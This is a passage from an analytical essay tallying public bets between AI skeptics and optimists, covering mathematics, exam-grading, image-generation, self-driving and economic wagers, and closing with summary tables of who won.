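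OpenAI put the cost at less than $2,000 a problem, about a fiftieth of the budget that Besiroglu's terms allowed for a paper. But Willison (2026) pointed out in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the company did not say how many other problems it had spent similar amounts on without solving them. The real cost per success could be much higher.

Litt conceded within days. He told the Canadian site Be Giant that the models had still not met the terms, but that he expected them to do so very soon. Besiroglu had agreed to let Litt judge the bet even though Litt had money on the other side, and Litt ruled against himself with more than three years left. A less generous skeptic could have waited until 2030, so the date of this result partly reflects Litt's character.

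### What Litt thinks he got wrong

In Be Giant's interview *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, Litt says he was wrong to expect slower progress and to expect models to do mathematics more the way people do.

In early 2025 the models already had far more mathematical knowledge than any one person. Litt reasoned that a human with that much knowledge would almost certainly do excellent work, and since the models were not doing it, they must lack something important. He now thinks some of the missing abilities were much easier to acquire than he had supposed, and others were unnecessary because the models' strengths could make up for them.

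He had also assumed that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, which he says is "definitely not true". The models' high-quality work covers a fairly small part of what mathematicians do, and they still lack many of the skills that people use to do good mathematics. He says this may change within a year.

The terms require number theory papers at the *Annals* level but don't specify how broad the AI's ability has to be. A strict judge could have required a system that can write such papers across most of the subject. Litt read the terms more narrowly, so his concession is evidence that he expects machines to write some outstanding papers soon, but not that he thinks they can replace number theorists. He was still partly skeptical about that in August 2026.

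### The mathematics list

| Entry | Stake | What the optimist needed | Deadline | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Litt v. Besiroglu, 2025 | $750 against $250 | AI can write *Annals*-level number theory papers | March 2030 | Optimist, conceded August 2026 |
| Vassar v. azsantosk, 2023 | $500 | AI wins olympiad gold | 2026 | Probably optimist, unconfirmed |
| Christiano v. Yudkowsky, 2021–22 | None (forecast list) | AI wins olympiad gold | July 2025 | Optimist |

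The $500 bet between Michael Vassar and the optimist, who writes as azsantosk, came out of a Twitter exchange in May 2023. In *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, azsantosk explained that he would win even if the AI was closed-source, so the results of July 2025 appear to satisfy the terms. But it isn't clear whether Vassar has paid or whether Zvi Mowshowitz, the agreed adjudicator, ever had to rule, so the main count leaves this bet out for now.

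Optimists have won one of the money bets and skeptics have won none. If Vassar has settled, optimists have won two. The strict rule against counting concessions also excludes Litt's bet, which leaves no confirmed result in mathematics on the main list.

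## Settled bets on language, images and reasoning tests

Daniel Litt conceded once he was sure he would lose. Two months after making his bet about exam papers, Bryan Caplan already expected to lose, but he did not concede, and the bet is still formally open. The other well-documented bet on language and images, about whether AI could draw five odd scenes, ran its full three years, and the optimist won.

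### Caplan's exams

In the weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, several of Caplan's friends told him how good it was. Alex Tabarrok said that existing AIs could already beat most of their economics students. Caplan gave ChatGPT the midterm from his autumn 2022 labour economics class, and it scored 31 out of 100, a D. He took this as support for his suspicion that enthusiasts were showing off only the best output. Barnett recalls in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson compared this complaint to calling a chess-playing horse unimpressive because it won only three games out of ten.

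Barnett then proposed the bet. By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses. The AI gets one attempt at each exam, and Caplan grades it as he would a student. Barnett wins $500 if the AI earns an A or A-minus on at least five exams, and otherwise Caplan wins $500. Barnett paid his $500 in January 2023. Tabarrok hears any appeal and can replace a flawed or unfairly graded exam with an older one, but the bet is cancelled if he throws out more than four.

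Caplan was skeptical of new technologies in general, not just language models. He estimated that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver, and wrote that AI fandom looked to him like "a mass hysteria". A reader answered that anyone who relies on that base rate will say no to everything and be right at least 95% of the time, but will miss every technology that transforms the world until it is too obvious to ignore.

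Caplan later said he had expected the AI to get a C in 2023, a B three years later, and an even mix of A's and B's by 2029. If each of the six exams were a coin toss between an A and a B, the AI would get at least five A's only 7 times in 64, or about 11% of the time. By his own forecast, he had close to a 90% chance of winning a bet at even odds. The coin-toss model overstates his chances, because an AI good enough for an A on one of his exams is probably good enough for an A on the others.

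### Two A's in two months

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and one of Caplan's readers, Collin Gray, ran the same midterm on it. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan (2023) gave the model's answers 73 out of 100. An A started at 60, and the score would have been the fourth highest in the class. Barnett ran the exam separately, tried to copy Caplan's strict grading, and gave GPT-4 a 66.

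GPT-4's answers differed between the two runs. One question asked whether severe imperfections in the credit market would make a selfish person keener to stay in education. GPT-4 said "false" in the run Caplan graded and got 4 out of 10, but said "true" in Barnett's run and got full marks. In both runs it missed that licensing car mechanics would raise their wages, which is basic supply and demand. Barnett wrote that he was not yet sure GPT-4 was good enough to win him the bet. A reader of Caplan's post thought the format hurt GPT-4's performance because it had to answer "true" or "false" before writing out any reasoning.

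Caplan first suspected that his blog post about the January test had got into GPT-4's training data. Friends assured him that it had not, but he tried again with an exam for a course he had never taught before, so the model could not have seen any old papers. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan (2023) wrote "This is the real deal" and reported that GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90, the highest in the class.

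Several readers thought the second exam partly tested agreement with Caplan. One question asked whether an effective altruist, someone who tries to do the most good per dollar, should fund a universal basic income or an experiment with one. GPT-4 lost five of the fifteen marks, partly for missing what Caplan called the real point of an experiment, which was to convince believers that the policy was misguided. A student could lose those marks by disagreeing with him. Any such effect would have made an A harder to get.

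### Why the exam bet is still open

After the first A, Caplan wrote that base rates had "clearly failed" him, but that he was not conceding because he still had a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. That estimate roughly fits an AI with a 90% chance of an A on each exam, which would fall short of five A's about 11% of the time. Barnett had paid in advance, and Caplan mentioned that inflation was eroding the value of what he would have to repay, so he gained a little by waiting.

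There is no public sign that he has conceded or paid since. Metaculus' *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024) quotes a vow he wrote for bettors, which includes a promise to "admit defeat, pay promptly" after losing. A year after GPT-4's two A's, the same page said that he had yet to lose a public bet. In October 2024, Metaculus' *When will Bryan Caplan first announce that he lost a bet?* (2020) was still open, and the forecasters' median guess was January 2025. In July 2025, a prediction market on the exam bet was still running and gave Caplan a 7% chance, according to the related questions listed beside Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*

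Caplan has not broken his vow, because nobody has yet given an AI the six exams. Barnett conceded his 2022 bet in the same month that GPT-4 got its first A. The main list therefore includes Barnett's bet but not Caplan's, although both men thought they had very probably lost.

### Five scenes for an image generator

In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, noticed that OpenAI's new image generator, DALL-E 2, often drew the right things in the wrong arrangement. When asked for a red sphere on a blue cube, with a yellow pyramid to the right and a green table underneath, it produced most of the shapes and colours but did not put each where it belonged. Researchers call the missing ability compositionality. Alexander guessed that a slightly better language model would solve most such problems and that they would go away "with a few months of future research".

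A commenter called Vitor thought this was naive. He wrote that systems like DALL-E could not understand meaning in ways that required an internal model of the world, and called this "the very heart of the issue". Truly solving it seemed to him "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building general human intelligence. He pointed out that Alexander had been too optimistic two years earlier about how fast language models would grow, and he offered to bet.

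Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* sets out the terms. On 1 June 2025 the two men would give five prompts to the best image generator available, which Alexander could choose, and make ten images for each. Alexander would win if, for three or more prompts, at least one of the ten images was correct "in every particular". Each man staked $100, and the writer Gwern would judge any disagreement. Some generators refused to draw people, so they agreed that robots could replace people in the images.

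Each prompt specified a style as well as a scene. The table shows which scenes the leading model got right at each stage.

| Scene | DALL-E 2, June 2022 | Imagen, September 2022, by Alexander's count | The same Imagen pictures, by the graders' count | DALL-E 3, January 2024 | GPT-4o, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stained glass: woman in a library, raven on her shoulder holding a key | No | No | No | No | Yes |
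| Oil painting: man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Digital art: child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 3D render: astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Pixel art: farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Total | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

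Alexander claimed victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He had persuaded Google to run the prompts on Imagen, its unreleased image generator, and he judged that it got three of the five scenes right. Parti, another Google model, got two right within the ten images allowed for each scene, and a third only in its eleventh image. Since Google had announced Imagen in May 2022, he thought AI had probably reached the required level before he and Vitor made the bet.

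His readers disagreed, and the argument grew until Edwin Chen of Surge AI, a company that employs people to rate AI output, had his staff look at the pictures. They accepted only the cat picture. None of the llamas had a bell on its tail (one had something more like a globe). In the last scene, the farmer was not recognisable and the basketballs were mostly orange. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait the full three years.

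Chen's staff returned to the bet in January 2024 and made ten images per prompt with each of two newer generators. Surge AI reports that Midjourney failed on all fifty images. DALL-E 3 drew the cat correctly in nine of ten images and the farmer in two, so it got two of the five scenes right at least once. It never put the bell on the llama's tail or the key in the raven's mouth.

The astronaut and the fox came closest to being a third success. The company showed two of these pictures to professional image prompt writers, without telling them the original prompt, and asked them to describe what they saw. One described the first fox as wearing red lipstick but floating in front of the astronaut. In the second picture the astronaut was holding the fox, but one describer thought a cherry was coming out of its mouth and another saw its tongue sticking out. This was a fair way to settle a close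 call, since knowing the prompt could not influence what the describers saw.

In December 2024 Alexander gave three out of five to a set of pictures posted online from Google's Imagen 3. He could not reach Chen to confirm the score, so he left the bet open. On 1 June 2025 a reader made pictures with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and all five scenes were right at the first attempt. Gwern agreed that Alexander had clearly won. The colour of the basketball was again in doubt, but Gwern was willing to call it red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. The other four scenes were correct regardless.

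### Right about 2025, wrong about 2023

Alexander first guessed that the problem would disappear within months. By the graders' count, the two generators they tested still fell short after nineteen months, so he would have lost a bet on that informal forecast.

Other forecasters made the same mistake with better information. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) opened on December 22, 2022, after Chen's staff had given Imagen one out of five, and it required Chen to be satisfied. The 85 forecasters put the chance of a win at 90%. Alexander gives a figure of 62% for prediction markets on the same question. The January 2024 grading showed that no model had won, and some market users responded by insulting Chen.

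The Metaculus forecasters, at 90%, had left only a 10% chance for what happened. By the method Christiano proposed for his exchange with Yudkowsky, someone who had given the question a 50% chance would have gained a factor of five in credibility relative to them. The market users, at 62%, would have lost much less. The forecasters may have partly misjudged how strict Chen would be, but almost any judge would have failed the llama and raven pictures.

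So with the same prompts and the same pass mark, the skeptic would have won a bet settled at the end of 2023, and the optimist would have won one settled in June 2025. The tally leaves out the optimists' early miss because the forecasters were anonymous.

### The language and images list

| Bet | Stake | What the optimist needed | Deadline | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander v. Vitor, 2022 | $100 | An image generator draws three of five scenes | June 2025 | Optimist |
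| Barnett v. Caplan, 2023 | $500 | An AI earns A's on five of six exams | January 2029 | Open, not counted |

The optimists have one win here and the skeptics have none. The main list has no entry for reasoning tests alone, because the 2022 offer by Barnett and Besiroglu is listed under real-world use.

Besiroglu also made a bet with Mike Knoop, co-founder of the ARC Prize, a competition for solving abstract puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. The title of a market listed beside Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* describes it as a bet on "Deep Learning vs Program Synthesis". In early 2025, traders gave Besiroglu an 87% chance of winning. The stake, deadline, test and result are not on public record, so the bet is not on the list.

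The disagreement is probably about whether deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, is enough to beat the ARC-AGI competition. Knoop and Chollet (2024) wrote in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* that it was "not enough" and proposed adding program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that solves the puzzle. A bet on that claim would need careful terms, because many successful systems, including AlphaGo, combine neural networks with search, and either side could count them as support.

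Two other bets are still running. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, has bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to convince people in conversation that it is human. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, has a bet with Miles Brundage about the state of AI at the end of 2027.

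### A limit in principle and a list of tasks

Vitor had claimed much more than the bet could test. He thought image generators lacked an internal model of the world, and other commenters said that following a prompt exactly would take a deep understanding of grammar and a new paradigm beyond language models. The bet tested image generators on five sentences. Vitor accepted them as a fair test of his view, so the outcome is evidence against it, but the lenient terms make it weaker evidence about understanding.

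Suppose a generator draws each scene correctly only one time in ten. If its attempts are independent, ten attempts give it about a 65% chance of producing at least one correct picture of a given scene, and about a 77% chance of succeeding on three or more of the five scenes and winning the bet. Few people would say that a system that fails nine times out of ten understands what it was asked to draw. Caplan's terms were much stricter in this respect, allowing a single attempt at each exam and only one failure.

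GPT-4o got all five scenes right on its first attempt, far better than the bet required. Scott Alexander concedes on Astral Codex Ten that the judges had probably been right to reject the earlier models, which were "sort of blundering about". He then tried a longer prompt, asking for a fox in lipstick holding a basketball, reading a newspaper with a particular headline and carrying on its shoulder a raven with a key in its mouth. GPT-4o could not get it quite right.

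A skeptic can take that failure as a sign that the model is still doing something different from a person, since a careful person can follow instructions of almost any length. Alexander thinks the difference is one of degree. He compares the model to a person trying to remember a long prompt after hearing it once, and expects models to overcome the problem when they can draw part of a picture, check the prompt and continue. He admits that he cannot prove this, and that the model, unlike the person, has access to the prompt the whole time.

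A better test of the disagreement would use prompts of increasing length, written after the developers had finished the model. If accuracy collapsed at the same length in successive generations of models, that would support Vitor, but if that length kept rising, it would support Alexander. In 2024, Chen's company noted that the five prompts were not very detailed and doubted that the bet measured image understanding well, though it was confident that someone would win it by 2025.

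The terms also let Alexander choose any image generator, however it worked, so he could have won with either a larger version of DALL-E 2 or a system built on an entirely new principle. His claim that ordinary progress would be enough therefore needs evidence from outside the bet, such as a comparison of how the models were built.

A bet with a deadline can refute a skeptic who says AI will never do something, but it can't confirm that claim. If GPT-4o had failed, Vitor would have won $100, but nobody could have concluded that the task was AI-complete, since a model might have passed a year later. Levy and Tromp won bets of this kind, but neither needed the task to be impossible.

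Caplan, by contrast, had not claimed a limit in principle. He had a low opinion of new technologies in general, and an exam was a convenient way to bet on it. One reader of the original announcement doubted that exam results would mean much, since what AIs do in school has little overlap with the skills people need at work. After the first A, Caplan called GPT-4 "the exception that proves the rule". He gave up his prediction about exams, but in his bet with Holden Karnofsky he still predicted that AI, like electricity or the internet, would take decades to have its full effect on the economy.

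## Bets on robots, self-driving cars and the economy

Caplan gave up his forecast about exams but kept his forecast about the economy. The 2022 offer by Barnett and Besiroglu is a good test of whether the first kind of forecast can fail while the second holds, because its seven conditions ranged from answering multiple-choice questions to putting away the dishes. The same people bet on all seven with the same deadline, so differences in bettors or timing cannot explain why only some came true.

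### Seven events and one deadline

Barnett and Besiroglu bet that at most one of the seven events would happen. Tomás B., a reader of the forum where they posted the offer, staked $500 against their $500 on the version ending on 1 January 2026, and Nathan Helm-Burger took the 2030 version. A third reader thought he had also accepted, but Barnett told him they had never finalised the bet.

Other readers made forecasts without betting money. One wrongly expected all seven events by 2024, and another, who worked with robots, wrongly expected none by 2026.

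| Event | What the terms required | Status on 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects | Above 80% in every subject | Probably met |
| MATH, a set of school competition problems | Above 90% without a calculator | Met |
| APPS, a set of programming problems | Above 80% on the hardest group, at the first attempt | Unclear |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | Gold medal | Met in July 2025 |
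| One very large training run | 10^30 calculations, or $1 billion of computing | Unclear |
| Robot that puts away the dishes | Errors below 1%, at most 20% slower than a person | Apparently not met |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Not met |

The optimists needed two events. The olympiad gold is the firmest, because the offer borrowed Christiano's criteria and dropped the open-release rule. The other is MATH, where the best score was 69.6% at the end of June 2023, according to *AI forecasting two years in*, and passed 90% well before the deadline. A stubborn skeptic could still have objected, since the terms excluded results from models that had seen test questions in training. One reader cited a later paper as evidence that this had happened with MATH. Another replied that the paper had changed the numbers in the problems, which can make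 them harder for people too, and had not tested people on the new versions.

The doubtful conditions show that even a detailed bet leaves room for argument. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU in March 2023, but that does not mean it passed 80% in all 57 subjects, and Barnett doubted that it had. When the British government announced a £900 million supercomputer, a reader suggested that it could meet the training-run condition. Barnett answered that the money had to be spent on a single run. The offer's wording, "hardware that would cost $1bn", was easy to misread.

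One person who reviewed the terms three years later counted the benchmarks and the mathematics as met and the two physical conditions as still unmet. On the Tesla condition, The Next Web's *Tesla settles a fatal Full Self-Driving crash lawsuit* reports that the software is still labeled "Supervised" and that a federal safety investigation is open. According to Electrek, the regulator began the investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian, and upgraded it in March 2026. None of this measures mistakes per mile, but the terms required cars that could drive between any two legal locations in the US without intervention, and Tesla itself had to publish the error rate.

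With the same bettors and the same date, AI met the conditions on tests but not those on physical tasks. Part of that difference comes from the thresholds. A model could meet the MATH condition while getting nearly one answer in ten wrong, whereas the robot had to succeed more than 99 times in 100 and the car had to go 100,000 miles between serious errors. A robot might have met the condition if it had only needed to put away nine plates in ten.

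### Why Barnett paid early

Barnett began to doubt his side of the bet within a few months. In mid-2022 Google's Minerva model scored above 50% on MATH, and he put his chance of winning at 50% for the 2026 deadline and 25% for 2030. He then downloaded the problems, having previously seen only examples that people chose for their blogs, and found that many only required putting numbers into a formula. The earlier record of 6.9%, which had made the test look hard, came from a version of GPT-2, a small model that was already old.

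By November Barnett expected to lose, and on 16 March 2023 he conceded, although the best score on the MATH benchmark was still far from 90% and the olympiad gold was more than two years away. He wanted to settle the matter, thought any win would be on a technicality, and did not look forward to years of people declaring victory early. One winner accepted the money for AI safety equipment but reserved the right to return it if progress turned out to be slow. In early 2025, Manifold traders gave Barnett and Besiroglu an 8% chance of winning on the 2026 terms.

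Barnett is unusually hard on himself in his retrospective on the bet. He wrote that the trends on MMLU and in computing power already pointed to a loss, and that programs could pass the APPS tests without being correct. He still thought he had been "fundamentally right" only about the robot condition. He was "not sure what I was thinking" with the Tesla condition, because self-driving was already quite good and most people drive well over 100,000 miles in their lives. That was an overcorrection, since the Tesla condition had still not been met by the deadline.

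The person whose alarmed post had prompted the offer was closer to right on this point. He argued in 2022 that driving and handling objects require excellent video modelling and solutions to control problems that have little to do with the intelligence needed to write software, so dangerous AI could arrive while cars still could not drive themselves. The part about cars has held up so far.

### Christiano's dozen bets on driverless taxis

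Christiano, the skeptic in the olympiad exchange, was an optimist about cars. In *Self-driving car bets*, Christiano (2023) reports that he bet at even odds in early 2016 that the public would be able to hail driverless cars in ten US cities by July 2023. He made similar bets about a dozen times because so many people disagreed with him. By the deadline, only Phoenix, where a service opened in 2022, clearly met the standard.

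He had put the chance at 60% in April 2016 and below 50% by 2018. Looking back, he thought 30–40% would have been right given what he had learned from 10 to 20 hours of reading and conversation. The three people he consulted who worked on self-driving cars had told him that even 50% was crazy. He had discounted their view because seven years is a long time and people often overrate the obstacles they face. He now gives more weight to that kind of skepticism, but he calls the change small because someone who says 60% should expect to lose quite often.

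In 2023 he guessed that ten of the fifty largest US cities would have a driverless-taxi service in about two and a half years. Almost three years later, he told a reader that Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, listed eleven such cities, although he thought a few still had waiting lists. Waymo served most routes in San Francisco, and he guessed that it had about a quarter of the market there. The capability he had bet on therefore arrived about three years after his deadline, and McCarthy's delay in chess may have been longer.

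Christiano lost in both directions, by expecting cars too soon and the olympiad gold too late.

### Carmack and Atwood

John Carmack, the programmer behind the game Doom, has bet Jeff Atwood, co-founder of the programming site Stack Overflow, $10,000 that fully driverless cars will be "commercially available for passenger use in major cities" by 1 January 2030. The money will go to a charity the winner chooses. Under the terms in Atwood's *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, the cars must reach level 5 on the scale published by the engineering body SAE, which means they do all the driving in all conditions. The bet makes exceptions only for natural disasters and emergencies. A major city is any of the ten most populous in the United States.

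Phoenix is one of those ten. A passenger there can already get into a Waymo, choose a destination and pay no attention to the road, as the plainer part of the terms describes. If the terms required only that, Carmack would have a good case today. But Waymo's cars drive only within set service areas, which makes them level 4. Level 5 has no such limits, so on a strict reading Carmack needs a car that can also cope with country roads and snow. Atwood is ahead on the terms as written, though city passengers can already get much of what they would care about.

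In about 2010, when his daughter was a baby, the journalist Ryan Avent made a similar bet with another journalist, Tim Lee. Avent bet $500 that self-driving cars would be ready before she turned sixteen in 2026. According to National Review, the test was whether they would be widely available to people without a driving licence. It is debatable whether eleven cities counts as widely available, and neither man has publicly claimed the money.

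Other challenges never became bets. On New Year's Eve 2020, comma.ai, a driver-assistance company founded by George Hotz, offered to bet Elon Musk $10,000 that Tesla would not reach level 5 within the year. According to Tesla North's *Tesla Autopilot vs Openpilot* (2021), Musk replied that the software would be much safer than an average driver that year but that he could not speak for regulators. The company offered to bet on that claim instead, with a month of test drives the following January. The two sides did not agree on terms.

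### Revenue, jobs and growth

Optimists have done better on bets about software sales than on bets about cars. In August 2020 Metaculus opened a question on whether the economist Robin Hanson would win a bet that OpenAI's GPT models would earn less than $1 billion from customers before 2025. Metaculus' *Will Robin Hanson win a bet* (2020) resolved "no", so Hanson's side lost. But the question lists no opponent or odds, and he may only have been offering to bet. The main list omits it for the same reason it omits Levy's second chess wager.

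The bet on an AI market crash is also off the list. Remmelt, the skeptic, would win if two of three things happened: OpenAI's annual revenue fell below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's fell below $400 million, or Nvidia's data-centre sales fell below $8.5 billion in a quarter. By early 2026, a reader of *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* had worked out that both AI companies had already passed their thresholds for 2025 and 2026. The other party, Marcus Abramovitch, agreed and said he had asked for payment.

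Bets on jobs and growth are still open. In the comments on the same wager, Vasco Grilo and David Manheim agreed to bet on unemployment, and Grilo announced the bet in September 2025. Manheim wins $2,000 if the US rate averages more than 8% over 2027 and otherwise pays $1,000, so he breaks even if the chance of that is one in three. The rate was 4% in 2024. Manheim had first talked about the rate passing 8% at any point before the end of 2027. A short spike would satisfy that condition, so Grilo's twelve-month average is considerably harder to reach.

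In February 2026 the essayist Freddie deBoer offered a broader wager to Scott Alexander, who won the bet on image generators. In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, deBoer complains that commentators treat imminent upheaval as the default view, and argues that "tomorrow will be mostly like today" is always the safest assumption. His proposal, quoted in Kling's *AI and the Economy*, is that the economy will stay basically "normal" through February 2029, as measured by unemployment, GDP, wages and inequality. He chose these measures because he thinks nobody can define AGI well enough to bet on, so its promoters can keep changing the definition.

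The offer isn't a bet unless Alexander accepts it. It would also test less than deBoer hopes. Plenty of people who expect very capable AI by 2029 think the economy will take longer to show it, and they could take deBoer's side without agreeing with him about AI. Barnett, for example, said in 2023 that over two years his median date for AI that does very well in college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, and his date for AI that radically transforms human life had moved from about 2070 to 2047. Nearly everything he had learned made him expect both sooner, but the two dates were still 22 years apart.

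### The real-world list

| Bet | Stake | What the optimist needed | Deadline | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Besiroglu v. Tomás B. and Helm-Burger, 2022 | $500 against $500, and $500 against $1,500 | Two of seven events | January 2026 and January 2030 | Optimists, conceded 2023 |
| Christiano v. about a dozen people, from 2016 | Even odds, amounts unknown | Driverless taxis in ten US cities | July 2023 | Skeptics, off the main list |
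| Hanson v. unknown, 2020 | Unknown | GPT models earn $1 billion | End of 2024 | Optimist, off the main list |
| Carmack v. Atwood | $10,000 | Level 5 cars in a major city | January 2030 | Open |
| Lee v. Avent | $500 | Self-driving cars widely available | 2026 | No settlement reported |
| Manheim v. Grilo, 2025 | $1,000 against $2,000 | US unemployment averages over 8% | End of 2027 | Open |

Only one settled entry in this section meets the rules for the main list, and the optimists won it. It covers two wagers, which count as one because they depended on the same events. Adding Christiano's and Hanson's bets would make the tally two wins for optimists and one for skeptics. Christiano's dozen bets would also count as one, since the same ten cities decided them all.

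This is very little evidence, and the one counted win is misleading about robots and self-driving cars, because neither the robot nor the Tesla had met its condition when the skeptics conceded. Nobody on the main list has yet won or lost money over something a machine did on a road or in a kitchen.

### Why use lags behind test scores

Christiano thinks one of the most important lessons of self-driving cars is how large the gap is between "pretty good" and "actually good enough", which he had underestimated as an outsider to the field. For example, a car that completes 99% of its ten-mile trips without a major mistake would still make one every thousand miles, 100 times the rate the 2022 terms allowed.

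He also warns against applying this to everything. Driving depends unusually heavily on vigilance because most of it is easy and the rare bad moments matter most, whereas software engineers can test and check their work before anyone relies on it. If that's right, AI should spread faster in office work than on roads, and the early growth of chatbot revenue is consistent with that.

Power and price also limit a car's computer. A chatbot can run on as many data-centre chips as its owner will pay for, but a car has to carry its computer. A reader of Christiano's post roughly estimated that the 36-watt chip in a Tesla Model 3 uses about 0.36 of the battery's 55 kilowatt-hours over ten hours of driving, less than 1% of the range. A computer ten times as powerful would take more than 6% and add thousands of dollars to the price, and one a hundred times as powerful would make the car impractical.

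Lee's case against Avent rested largely on liability and regulation. When a person causes a crash, the damages are usually limited to that person's insurance. When a self-driving car causes one, the victim sues the manufacturer, and a jury is unlikely to care that the car is safer on average. Regulators also have reason to delay, because the public blames them for a death caused by a car they approved but not for deaths that earlier approval would have prevented. Lee thought this could push approval past 2026 even if the technology was ready. Proving that it is ready also takes time. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) argued in January that the evidence was still insufficient.

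Customers and the public also affect how quickly driverless cars spread. Christiano thinks the pandemic was a major setback for ride-hailing, and some protesters have stopped driverless cars by putting traffic cones on them. Test scores don't measure these obstacles, so a bettor who extrapolates from scores will tend to predict deployment too early.

### Why the terms are harder to write

Bets on whether a service is available can be harder to settle than bets on exam results, because a service can be partly available for years. When Christiano's deadline arrived, one reader listed eight cities where Cruise, a rival of Waymo, was operating or might soon start, and another asked whether they counted. According to one reply, Cruise had a waiting list in San Francisco and served many of its users only between 10pm and 5am in half the city. Eight cities would not have been enough to win the bet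 anyway, but an optimist might have won a looser bet on five cities because of a service that soon disappeared. The roboticist Brooks, who publishes a yearly scorecard of his own predictions, later reported that Cruise had stopped rides in all six cities where it had begun operating, and that human operators had been intervening in almost 5% of rides.

Prediction markets have the same problem. When Tesla started carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, the market odds of a launch fell because the market required a service open to the public, and Tesla had invited only selected riders, many of them well-known fans (Fortune, 2025).

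In bets on the economy, it is often hard to find a number that tracks the disagreement. Remmelt expected investment in AI to collapse while subscriptions largely held up. Abramovitch objected to measuring investment because it could fall for other reasons, such as interest rates or tariffs. Both saw that a company could also distort the figures by adding a small funding round or refusing to sell shares at a lower price. They settled on revenue. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, a reader was puzzled that Remmelt would not have won the bet if the crash he thought most likely had happened.

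A bet settled by a clear statistic can also be won for reasons unrelated to AI. Manheim expects AI to contribute to unemployment, but an ordinary recession would also win him the bet. The $240,000 growth bet is otherwise carefully worded, but under *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, MacAskill's side collects as soon as the official figures show a 15% rise, whatever caused it. The risk that something other than AI decides the bet is small at 15%, because no ordinary boom comes close, but much larger at the levels deBoer's measures might reach.

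Karnofsky and Caplan tried to avoid relying on official statistics. Caplan must pay Karnofsky $5,000 if Caplan himself judges it "plausible" that world output has quadrupled or halved "conceptually, as opposed to officially". This protects Karnofsky if official statistics miss the value of new kinds of goods, but it makes the result depend on Caplan's opinion two decades from now, when Caplan will have a financial interest in the answer.

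## Adding up the results and adjusting for the odds

Seven bets from the four domains meet the rules for the main list. The forecast list has only one entry, the olympiad exchange between Christiano and Yudkowsky. Four more bets have a result, or something close to one, but fail a rule. The table lists all twelve. In the stakes column the optimist's share comes first, so 1:3 means the skeptic risked three times as much.

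| Made | Deadline | Domain | Skeptic | Optimist | Stakes | Winner | How it ended | When the capability arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | Aug 1978 | Games | Levy | McCarthy and three others | 1:1 | Skeptic | Match | 6 to 11 years late |
| 1974 | 1975 | Games | Levy | CHAOS programmers | 1:1, presumably | Skeptic | Deadline passed | Up to about 3 years late |
| 1977 | Probably 1978 | Games | Levy | Arlazarov | Vodka against Scotch | Optimist | On its terms | By the deadline |
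| 1997 | End of 2010 | Games | Tromp | Cook | 1:1 | Skeptic | Match | Up to 1 year late |
| 2016 | July 2023 | Real-world use | About a dozen people | Christiano | 1:1 | Skeptics | Deadline passed; not counted | About 3 years late |
| 2017 | End of 2018 | Games | Nintil | Brundage | $100 | Unclear | No agreed result; not counted | Disputed |
| 2020 | End of 2024 | Real-world use | Hanson | Unknown | Unknown | Optimist | Metaculus ruling; not counted | Early, date unclear |
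| 2021–22 | July 2025 | Mathematics | Christiano | Yudkowsky | None (8% against 16%) | Optimist | Christiano confirmed; forecast list | At the last contest allowed |
| April 2022 | Jan 2026 and Jan 2030 | Real-world use | Barnett and Besiroglu | Tomás B. and Helm-Burger | 1:1 and 3:1 | Optimists | Conceded 2023 | At least 5 months early, and 4 years early |
| June 2022 | June 2025 | Language and images | Vitor | Alexander | 1:1 | Optimist | Judge | 0 to 9 months early |
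| 2023 | 2026 | Mathematics | Vassar | azsantosk | $500 | Probably optimist | No payment reported; not counted | Early |
| March 2025 | March 2030 | Mathematics | Litt | Besiroglu | 1:3 | Optimist | Conceded Aug 2026 | Not yet at the concession |

Bets that are still open, such as Caplan's exams and Carmack's driverless cars, have no winner to count.

### Who is ahead

Each cell below gives the skeptics' wins and then the optimists'. Each column adds a category of bets to those in the column on its left, and the last adds the three uncounted bets that have a likely winner.

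| | Settled on their terms | Plus concessions | Plus public forecasts | Plus uncounted bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3–2 | 3–4 | 3–5 | 4–7 |
| Games | 3–1 | 3–1 | 3–1 | 3–1 |
| Mathematics | 0–0 | 0–1 | 0–2 | 0–3 |
| Language and images | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0–1 |
| Real-world use | 0–0 | 0–1 | 0–1 | 1–2 |
| Made before 2020 | 3–1 | 3–1 | 3–1 | 4–1 |
| Made in 2020 or later | 0–1 | 0–3 | 0–4 | 0–6 |

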